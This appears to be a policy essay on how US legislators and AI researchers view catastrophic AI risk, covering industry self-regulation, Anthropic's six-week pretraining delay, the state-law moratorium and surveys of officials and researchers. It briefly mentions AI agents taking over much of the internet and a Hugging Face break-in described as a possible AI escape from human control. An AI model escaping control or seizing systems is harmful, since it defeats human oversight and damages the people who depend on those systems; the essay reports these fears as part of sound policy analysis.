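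Self-regulation looks attractive if government rules are expensive. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports Johnson's view that the companies can halt their work at any time and that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than they are to understand it. He is right that the companies have more expertise, but he also complained that they had "no consensus" on what the guardrails should be, which is a problem if they are supposed to write them together.

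The companies say competition stops them from slowing down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, then the revenue to buy chips, then researchers who want to work on the best system. If all the companies delayed by agreement, none would lose ground to the others. But each would still gain by breaking the agreement, and outsiders could not easily detect the breach.

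American antitrust law is also an obstacle, which Johnson and Tillis did not mention, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back production. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". His plan has three steps, of which a company can take only the first by itself. Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

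Sen. Thom Tillis's "kind of Manhattan Project" deals with more of this than Johnson's proposal, since he wants consequences for companies that break the rules and is open to Congress codifying some of them. Experience in other industries suggests the consequences are the important part. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. It is widely considered a success, but a federal regulator backed it with the power to shut a plant down.

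The chemical industry tried self-regulation without that kind of pressure. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Canadian industry's trade association created a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care, which its American counterpart adopted in 1988. In "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the pollution records of American members and nonmembers and found that members were improving more slowly.

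AI companies have taken some costly steps voluntarily. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standard. On September 29, executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. Early in September, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

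Johnson also relies on product liability law, which he said would keep "everybody in check" (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*). The threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful, but only about damage they could be made to pay for. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a group of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be several years of Anthropic's revenue. A company can lose no more than it owns, however large the damage, so it will take too little care to prevent the worst cases. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

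### Anthropic's six weeks

The clearest test of self-regulation so far came on November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, although no incident had prompted the delay. He said the delay would be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

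Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is only weak evidence against the claim that a company that slows down alone will ruin its business, because Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks and one day's price can move for many reasons.

The delay may not have slowed progress much. Lifland's group estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic delayed only one stage of building one model, so most of the work that leads to more capable systems continued. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might simply be using the time and computers for later stages of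 training, as part of its normal cycle, which outsiders can't check.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. Lifland's group expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These figures come from a model with many assumptions. Gould and Bostock's similar estimate comes from the same model, so it isn't independent confirmation.

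If the estimate of two to three days is roughly right, Amodei can't say that the delay postponed dangerous systems by much, although the extra safety work may still be valuable. Nor can a legislator object that such a delay would let China win the race, because it would barely reduce an American company's lead. A slowdown long enough to make a large difference to safety would reduce that lead noticeably, and one company is unlikely to accept that voluntarily.

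### The moratorium on state AI laws

Legislators who believe that early regulation is harmful also have to contend with the states, which can regulate AI even if Congress does not. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium.

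Cruz took up the idea in the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money. He cited competition with China and the cost of obeying 50 different sets of rules. The conservative Heritage Foundation called the moratorium a "federal AI power grab". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said it would stop her state from enforcing "common-sense protections" for children against faked pornography. Cruz and Sen. Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some child safety laws, but Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

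Only Senator Tillis voted to keep the provision, but the margin was larger than the actual opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his deal collapsed, and other supporters had no reason to defend it once it was bound to fail.

That December, after Republican leaders failed to put a similar provision into the annual defense bill, Trump signed an executive order. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws, which could lead the states that had them to lose some broadband funding, and called for a single national standard. *The White House's AI Strongarming Frustrates Fellow Republicans* (2026), from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, judged the order's legal force weak. In March 2026, more than 50 Republican lawmakers from 22 states wrote to Trump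 that they were "deeply concerned" about the White House's efforts to shut down state regulation. The letter shows that some Republicans object as well as Democrats, but not what a typical Republican state legislator thinks, because Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors AI safety laws, helped organize it.

Companies can fairly complain about conflicting state laws on subjects such as hiring and chatbots, where legislatures have introduced hundreds of different bills. State laws on frontier safety conflict less than one might expect from the number of bills. New York passed its own law in 2025 and then agreed to bring it closer to California's. A developer can also often satisfy several states by following the strictest law.

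Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the 2026 proposals would pair an override of state AI laws with federal regulation. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would override state laws for three years and impose federal duties. The Senate draft would let regulators block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, Stan reported. Sen. Maria Cantwell has said she opposes an override if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call. In their September letter, ARI and its allies asked Congress for a minimum standard that states could build on. Amodei took nearly the same position in November, writing that states should be "free to go further in most areas". Anthropic's own draft, leaked a month earlier, would have overridden several state laws.

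Republican-led Florida has already gone further than most bills in Congress. In September it sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

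## What surveys of policymakers have found

Johnson, Cruz and Arrington have told reporters what they think of the warnings about AI, but most legislators have said much less. No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of Congress how likely an AI catastrophe is. The closest evidence comes from surveys of local officials, state legislators, British members of parliament (MPs), congressional aides and national security officials. In these groups, only a minority oppose regulating AI or think its risks will be easy to manage, and many have no settled opinion. But most of the questions were about harms such as surveillance and bias, which a legislator can worry about without fearing extinction.

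### Why legislators are hard to survey

The main difficulty in surveying Congress is that most members refuse to take part, and those who agree may not think like the others. The small size of Congress matters less, because if a third of its 535 voting members, picked at random, answered a question, the margin of error would be only about 6 percentage points. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of expert predictions, as saying that national security officials had likewise been "very difficult to reach".

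Elite surveys cover people who hold power or office, but their staff often give the answers. A busy legislator may hand the questionnaire to an aide, and some pollsters survey aides directly. *The Canvass 2025* (2025), a regular poll of Capitol Hill by Punchbowl News and LSG, surveyed chiefs of staff, legislative directors and press secretaries. These aides know a lot about what their bosses think, but they don't have to run for election.

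Researchers can avoid refusals by studying public statements instead, but party leaders, donors and voters also hear those statements. After Trump called the danger a hoax, a Republican who privately agreed with Jacob Coxon had a reason to keep quiet. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would say so only anonymously.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The United States has roughly 500,000 elected local officials, enough for researchers to draw proper samples. In "What Influences Attitudes About Artificial Intelligence Adoption" (2021), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 690 local officials whether they approved of particular uses of AI. The officials liked self-driving cars better than autonomous surgery, and those who said they were familiar with AI tended to approve of more uses. Officials of both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters. The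 questions were about adopting AI, not its dangers, so an official who opposed autonomous surgery may have thought only that the machines were not good enough yet.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked about harm and regulation more directly in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The polling organization CivicPulse questioned random samples of officials from counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. It received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

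Agreement among officials that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56 percent to 74 percent. It rose from 43 percent to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 percent to 84 percent among Democrats. The Republican increase was 16 points larger, but that difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' regression.

Across both waves, 83 percent of officials expected AI to increase surveillance in their communities by 2050, 69 percent expected more misinformation, and 53 percent expected American democracy to weaken. Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in any of these expectations after ChatGPT appeared. So officials seem to have become keener on regulation without becoming more convinced of these dangers, perhaps because AI now seemed close enough to matter.

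A broader question, about AI's overall effect up to 2100, gave a different result. The share of officials expecting a negative effect rose from 35 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2023, while the share expecting a positive effect fell from 37 percent to 22 percent. This question also measured the outcome of an experiment within the survey, so some answers may reflect what respondents had been shown first.

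Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on most risks, but Democrats were more favorable to nearly every policy, including rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", which 72 percent of all officials supported. An official who votes against an AI law may therefore expect the same harms as one who votes for it.

The two waves questioned different people, so it is unknown how many individuals changed their minds. Hatz and colleagues also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. During the second wave, Sam Altman testified to the Senate, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Either event could have influenced the answers. The researchers also warn that local officials may not resemble state or federal ones. The harms the researchers listed did not include loss of control or extinction.

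### State legislators

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports on a survey that was emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and completed by 129 offices in 44 states. Respondents chose between two views. One was that AI has tremendous benefits and that its social and ethical risks will be fairly easy to deal with. The other was that those risks "are a major concern" and innovators should take them more seriously. Overall, 73 percent chose the second view, as did 70 percent of Republicans. When asked whether it was better to start regulating now or to wait, 65 percent chose now, and the parties did not differ significantly.

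That is a clear majority against waiting, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, but fewer than 2 percent of the legislators answered. Suppose half of all state legislators thought the risks were a major concern, and 3 percent of them answered the survey, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The response rate would be 2 percent, close to the actual rate, and 75 percent of the answers would come from worried legislators. The sample resembles state legislators overall in sex, chamber and length of service, with slightly too many Republicans, but legislators interested in AI may still have been more likely to reply.

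The parties did disagree about how to regulate AI. Two thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8 percent wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own AI expertise.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators handled specific bills. In 2019 Idaho considered a law on the software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias, which opponents called a solution in search of a problem. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept one that gave the public access to the software's workings, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. Two years later,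 a Colorado bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a straight party-line vote.

General concern about "social and ethical risks" therefore did not predict votes well once a bill named a risk that the parties already disagreed about. The researchers studied only laws that passed, and only four cases, so they can't say how often this happens. Catastrophic risk may be different, since neither party had an established position on it in 2021.

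An even smaller, more recent poll, conducted by Gongwer-Werth on March 2, 2026, put six questions to members of the Ohio General Assembly, and 40 of the 132 answered anonymously. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), 73 percent of the Democrats wanted AI regulated at the federal level, while the largest group of Republicans, 40 percent, preferred state regulation. Another 8 percent of Republicans said AI shouldn't be regulated at all. The percentages are consistent with responses from 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, which would make the 8 percent two people.

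### Do stories work better than facts?

Before they helped conduct that survey of state legislators, Schiff and Schiff ran an experiment on the same population. In late 2021, they worked with a nonpartisan think tank to send each of about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only basic information about the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI.

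Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely to engage than the control group, and expert information had about the same effect. Legislators in both parties showed as much interest in emails about social and ethical effects as in emails about the economy and foreign competition. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

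This is the section's best evidence of cause and effect because the study used random assignment, but it measured only the effect on attention. The 30 percent increase is also relative, so if 10 percent of the control group had clicked, a story would have raised that to 13 percent. Someone who clicks on an account of a wrongful arrest may not be persuaded by it, and an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator.

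The result helps to explain what happened in September 2026. Researchers had published estimates of extinction risk for years, but dozens of members of Congress spoke up within three days of one employee's resignation. Coxon's account was both a story and expert testimony, so we can't tell which moved them. Schiff and Schiff did not test a story about extinction, which might attract more attention than a story about a wrongful arrest, or might put legislators off.

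### Members of parliament in Britain

British MPs answer surveys more readily than members of Congress do, because commercial pollsters run regular panels of them. In May 2023 YouGov surveyed 108 of the 650 MPs for Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 percent were optimistic about AI, and only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society.

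Only 6 percent of MPs believed that existing regulators had the necessary skills or expertise, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The government's plan for regulating AI at the time relied on those regulators. Carter reported in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that the parties hardly differed, with 7 percent of Conservative and 6 percent of Labour MPs expressing confidence. YouGov chose the 108 MPs it surveyed to match the makeup of the House of Commons, but a general election in 2024 replaced about half the House's members. MPs who expect AI to do a lot of good can still fear it, because they may also think there is a small chance of disaster.

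Signatures are a cruder and more recent measure. The campaign group ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to sign a statement that calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and cites the risk of extinction. By December 2025, more than 100 of the over 1,400 members of the two houses had signed. Fortune (2026) reported that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign by July 2026.

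The signers were self-selected, and signing is easy for a politician, so their number doesn't show how many parliamentarians are seriously worried. Those who haven't signed may disagree, or may never have read the statement. How the group recruited the signers is more informative. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the group began with no parliamentary contacts and had only about three employees working directly on British parliamentary advocacy. If such a small team could persuade more than 100 people, many of them probably weren't firmly opposed to the warnings beforehand.

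### Congressional staff and public statements

The largest recent survey in Washington is by Penta Group, a consultancy that advises companies on politics. Between February and April 2026 it questioned 2,060 people, including federal policymakers, senior staff in Congress and the agencies, and what it calls key opinion formers. Respondents picked three areas "in the greatest need of additional federal regulation" from a list. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports that 51 percent chose AI, the most for any area, compared with 34 percent for cryptocurrencies and 27 percent for healthcare costs. The figure for AI combines the answers of elected members with those of many unelected respondents, and those who chose it could have been thinking of chatbots for children, data centers or autonomous weapons.

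In a survey of Capitol Hill aides by CNCT's Capitol Pulse, 96 percent of aides to Democrats and 77 percent of aides to Republicans said that government should be the first to regulate AI, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. The other 23 percent of aides to Republicans chose private industry. HillFaith gives an overall figure of 86 percent but reports higher figures for aides both over and under 30, so the overall figure seems to be a simple average of the two parties' percentages. HillFaith doesn't say how many aides answered.

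A second Capitol Pulse survey found 57 percent in favor of a mix of federal and state rules, with the parties within a point of each other, HillFaith reported. Republican support for state laws was surprisingly high, given that Trump was trying to override them at the time. But *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), by Punchbowl News and LSG, found that only 11 percent of senior aides surveyed in April 2026 thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework, including 5 percent of Democratic aides and 18 percent of Republican ones. A member who wants a law but doesn't expect one to pass has little reason to study the subject.

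*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a post on LessWrong, is the only attempt to cover every member of Congress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member from 0 to 100 on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, or human-level AI), how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how far they saw AI as a race with China. The post compared these scores with a standard measure of political ideology.

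Claude found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, or 28 percent of Congress. About 20 members, split almost evenly between the parties, took AGI seriously. The members most worried about humanity were mostly Democrats, while the most conservative members were the most likely to talk only about China. Rep. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, was one of several who took AGI seriously but worried mainly about losing the race.

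The author describes the scores as noisy, and nobody had people score the same statements independently, which is the usual way to test whether a measure like this is reliable. The author did publish the data and code, check every quotation in the post, and spot-check some of the scores. The members named in the post therefore probably belong there, but these checks do much less to catch members the models missed.

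The post may have missed Rep. Jay Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI. It doesn't name him, yet eight months later he was talking about "warning shots". He may have changed his mind, or he may have been more worried in January than his public statements suggested.

A low score is also ambiguous, because a member who thinks the danger is a fantasy and a member who has never mentioned it can both score near zero. The post therefore helps find members who have expressed alarm, but it is nearly useless for counting those who don't fear AI.

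Penta's own scoring of 161 candidates in the primaries of June 2, 2026 has a similar problem. On a single scale from −100 ("shut it down") to +100 ("unleash the AI"), Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. That gap is much wider than the gap between the parties' views of AI's risks in the surveys of local officials and state legislators. Penta was scoring positions on policy, where the parties differ most, and primary candidates have a strong incentive to sound like their party.

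### National security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the only survey covered here that asked policymakers for the odds of catastrophe, with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute. It invited 350 people, and 111 completed the questionnaire between April 30 and July 15, 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents had worked for the US government, some as under secretaries or generals. Only about 16 had been members of Congress, congressional staff or employees of Congress's support agencies.

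The median respondent expected AI to reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people said it would never follow.

Respondents named misuse by adversaries, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, as the leading threat to national security, and 72 percent put it in their top three. Automated disinformation came second with 51 percent. Humans gradually handing over control to AI systems tied for third with 39 percent.

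When the questions moved to the worst outcomes, the answers depended heavily on the wording:

| What respondents estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent |
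| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents said below 1 percent |

Many respondents must therefore think that AI could escape human control without killing millions of people. This view is coherent, and the attack on Hugging Face soon afterwards could count as an example of such an escape. But "outside human control" might mean a rogue program that somebody shuts down after a day or a permanent loss of power over the world, and we can't tell from the median of 33 percent which the respondents had in mind.

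Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 percent, said less than 1 percent. Another 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit. The report emphasizes that 61 percent put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. But only 56 people answered both questions, so the 61 percent is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample. Nine of those 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it.

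The presentation also overstated the data. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years". The median estimate was 33 percent, so half of them thought this at least twice as likely not to happen as to happen.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who see AI as an important issue. The institute recruited people through its professional networks and their recommendations, and 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who think AI is unimportant would have been less likely to be in those networks or to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and was a partner in it, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, although it did not choose the answers.

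Some respondents were still skeptical. One thought that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and that this held back innovation. Another wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." (ASI means artificial superintelligence.) The second remark is a reasonable objection to the survey, since someone who rejects these concepts can't give a meaningful date for when AGI or ASI will arrive.

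### What legislators know about AI, and whether they use it

In April 2023 Fox News asked several members of Congress to rate their understanding of AI from one to ten. Sen. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, gave herself about 1.5, and Rep. Nancy Mace gave herself "eight or nine" (Raasch 2023). Rep. Ted Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, gave himself five because "there's a lot I don't know". The ratings are better evidence of confidence than of knowledge, since Mace probably did not know more about AI than Lieu, and people who know a subject well are often more aware of what they don't know.

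The surveys of larger groups also measured confidence. Just over half of the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed disagreed with the statement that, if they had to make decisions about AI, "I would feel adequately informed to do so". Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, guessed that "maybe 25" of about 430 House members were paying serious attention to AI policy, according to MeriTalk.

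Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, spoke to more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they never or rarely used AI. They included Sen. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee ("Heavens no"), and Rep. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that was considering the Obernolte–Trahan bill. Speaker Johnson said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it.

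The reporters did not take a random sample, so the two dozen nonusers could be typical of Congress or a conspicuous minority. They also found enthusiasts such as Sen. John Hickenlooper, 74, who uses AI "for everything" and could hardly believe that some senators didn't. Hawkins (2026) reported in *AI use surges among policymakers* that 27 percent of the people Penta surveyed said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. Much of that use may be by staff.

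Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, thought it helped legislators to have experience with AI. Pallone's office replied that nobody has to take heroin to know that it needs regulating. Pallone is right that experience isn't necessary for judging the harm, and a legislator would learn nothing from a few weeks with a chatbot about how an agent behaves in an unsupervised test. But a member who last tried AI in 2023, or who knows it only from bad email summaries, as Sen. Tim Kaine of Virginia does, may underestimate what it can do now and could easily conclude that the warnings are exaggerated.

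How much legislators use AI doesn't reliably predict how much they fear it. Neither Johnson nor Pallone uses AI, but Johnson thinks the fears are overstated, while Pallone calls it dangerous. Beyer uses it often and takes the risk of extinction seriously. Penta Group found that Democrats, who favor regulation more, were less likely than Republicans to use AI every day and more than twice as likely to avoid it entirely. That could mean that using AI makes people less afraid of it, or that people who fear it avoid it.

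### How common is the "I don't fear it" position?

None of these surveys put the four claims in the first section to legislators directly. The closest answers are below.

| Group | Skeptical answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22 (Jacobson and colleagues) | Social and ethical risks will not be too hard to address | 27 percent (24 of Democrats, 30 of Republicans) |
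| State legislators, 2021–22 (Jacobson and colleagues) | Better to wait than to start regulating now | At most 35 percent |
| Local officials, 2022–23 (Hatz and colleagues) | Disagree that government should regulate AI | 16 percent |
| Ohio legislators, 2026 (Axios) | No regulation of AI at all | 8 percent of Republicans, no Democrats |
| Congressional aides (HillFaith) | Private industry should regulate first | 23 percent on the Republican side, 4 on the Democratic |
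| National security practitioners, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Less than a 10 percent chance that AI escapes human control within ten years | 13 percent |

The shares of skeptics are all below 36 percent, even among Republicans, across different groups, years and pollsters. But worried people probably answer such surveys more often, so the true shares could well be higher.

A more serious limitation is that five of the six answers are not about catastrophe. The only evidence here on extinction points the other way, since most of the national security practitioners put the chance below 1 percent. Whether such a low estimate means a person does not fear AI depends on how much risk they would accept, and a third of the practitioners also set the acceptable risk of catastrophe below 1 percent.

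Policymakers may be more likely to have no opinion on the dangers of AI than to dismiss them. In Ohio, nine legislators could not say who should regulate AI, and only two wanted no regulation. Around a fifth to a quarter of local officials answered "I don't know" to several questions about AI's effects, and a search found no substantial statements from 151 members of Congress. Many of these silent members may be undecided, though advocates on both sides tend to treat them as opponents or allies.

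The last of the surveys with known dates closed on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face and almost two months before Coxon resigned. These surveys can't show whether those events made legislators more afraid of AI, or whether Trump's posts made Republicans less afraid.

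## How researchers see the risk, and how policymakers compare

AI researchers give human extinction a higher probability than most of the national security practitioners did, but very few of them mention it when asked what worries them about AI. Legislators can cite these findings to support either worry or skepticism. Both findings come from surveys of thousands of researchers, who were answering different questions.

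### Asking researchers for the odds

The most widely reported figures come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15 percent responded, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

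One group of 1,321 researchers, chosen at random, estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher figures. A second group got the same question with a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5 percent. A third group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause such an outcome. Its median was 10 percent, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause it and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, but the result suggests that many of the answers were rough guesses.

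An earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Sixty-eight percent thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

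AI Impacts had asked similar questions in 2016 and 2022, and the median was never below 5 percent. It ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by June 2026, so its latest published odds are three years old. There is a newer survey, but it is about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Researchers could want that because they worry about jobs or the power of a few companies, without thinking extinction is likely.

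### Asking researchers what worries them most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey, and analyzed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" without offering a list of options, and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

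No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 percent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1). Only 3.4 percent were about existential risk. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, called this "a clear corrective to the media hype" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* but also conceded that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more people had written about controlling AI or aligning it with human values.

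The sorting does make the share for existential risk look smaller, because related concerns had their own categories: alignment and control (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12 percent of the answers, which would be more than any single category. The true share is probably lower, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories.

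Only 9 percent of the researchers also thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of respondents to a British government survey of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But 51 percent of the researchers also agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and Narayanan and Kapoor would not consider it a normal technology if it arrived soon.

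### Why the two results can both be right

The UCL team asked for a ranking, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. Americans have roughly a 1 percent lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, but many drivers would say traffic is what bothers them most about driving. Similarly, a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance at some unknown date can still name misinformation as the bigger worry, because they are almost certain that AI is already spreading it.

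We can also check whether one population could have produced both results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers estimate the chance of extinction or something similar as follows:

- 40 of them say 1 percent
- 15 say 5 percent
- 25 say 20 percent
- 20 say 50 percent

The median is 5 percent, the mean is about 16 percent, and 45 people give at least 10 percent. These figures all match the AI Impacts results. If three or four of the 20 most worried people name extinction as their main worry, the UCL result fits too.

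The results are harder to reconcile among the most worried. Even if 12 of those 20 wrote something about losing control of AI, the other eight would think an extinction-scale disaster as likely as not and still worry more about something else. Some may have had engineered diseases in mind, which the UCL team would have classed as malicious use. Others may not have taken their own estimate very seriously, or the UCL survey may have reached less worried people.

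How researchers rank the risks is a poor guide to how much a legislator should care about each one. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an average loss of 400 million lives, which is far more than anyone expects from misinformation. A legislator can doubt the 5 percent, but the fact that few researchers ranked extinction first doesn't refute it.

### Was the AI Impacts survey biased toward alarm?

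Several researchers thought the survey exaggerated the risks of AI, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

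Other critics pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from backers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement that considers AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that it attracted junior researchers and people "keen to have their voices heard".

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers the charge about who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid, which gave people with no strong opinion a reason to answer. About 95 percent of those who answered the first question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest when extinction came up. Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought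 to smarter-than-human machines, since fear of AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey.

Half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more. Even if the bias were so large that these researchers were three times as likely as others to answer, they would still make up a quarter of the field.

But Grace's best evidence also gives a reason to doubt the forecasts. If people who barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everybody else, 5 percent may be just what an educated person writes down when asked about an unlikely disaster. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but defends them as proof that worry is common in the field and argues that any policy on AI rests on somebody's guess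 about the future.

The complaint about wording is harder to answer. AI Impacts admits that it can't tell how much of the 5 percent is literal extinction and how much is "disempowerment", and there are signs that extinction is the smaller part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent from an audience at Harvard that answered a slightly altered version of the question. The higher figure seems to be mainly because people who go to an event about AI risk are not typical.

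The UCL survey also has weaknesses. It reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The responses analyzed came from about 4 percent of the people invited. Participants were not paid, and a fifth of the completed surveys had to be dropped. A legislator who rejects the AI Impacts survey because of who answered should be at least as cautious about the UCL one.

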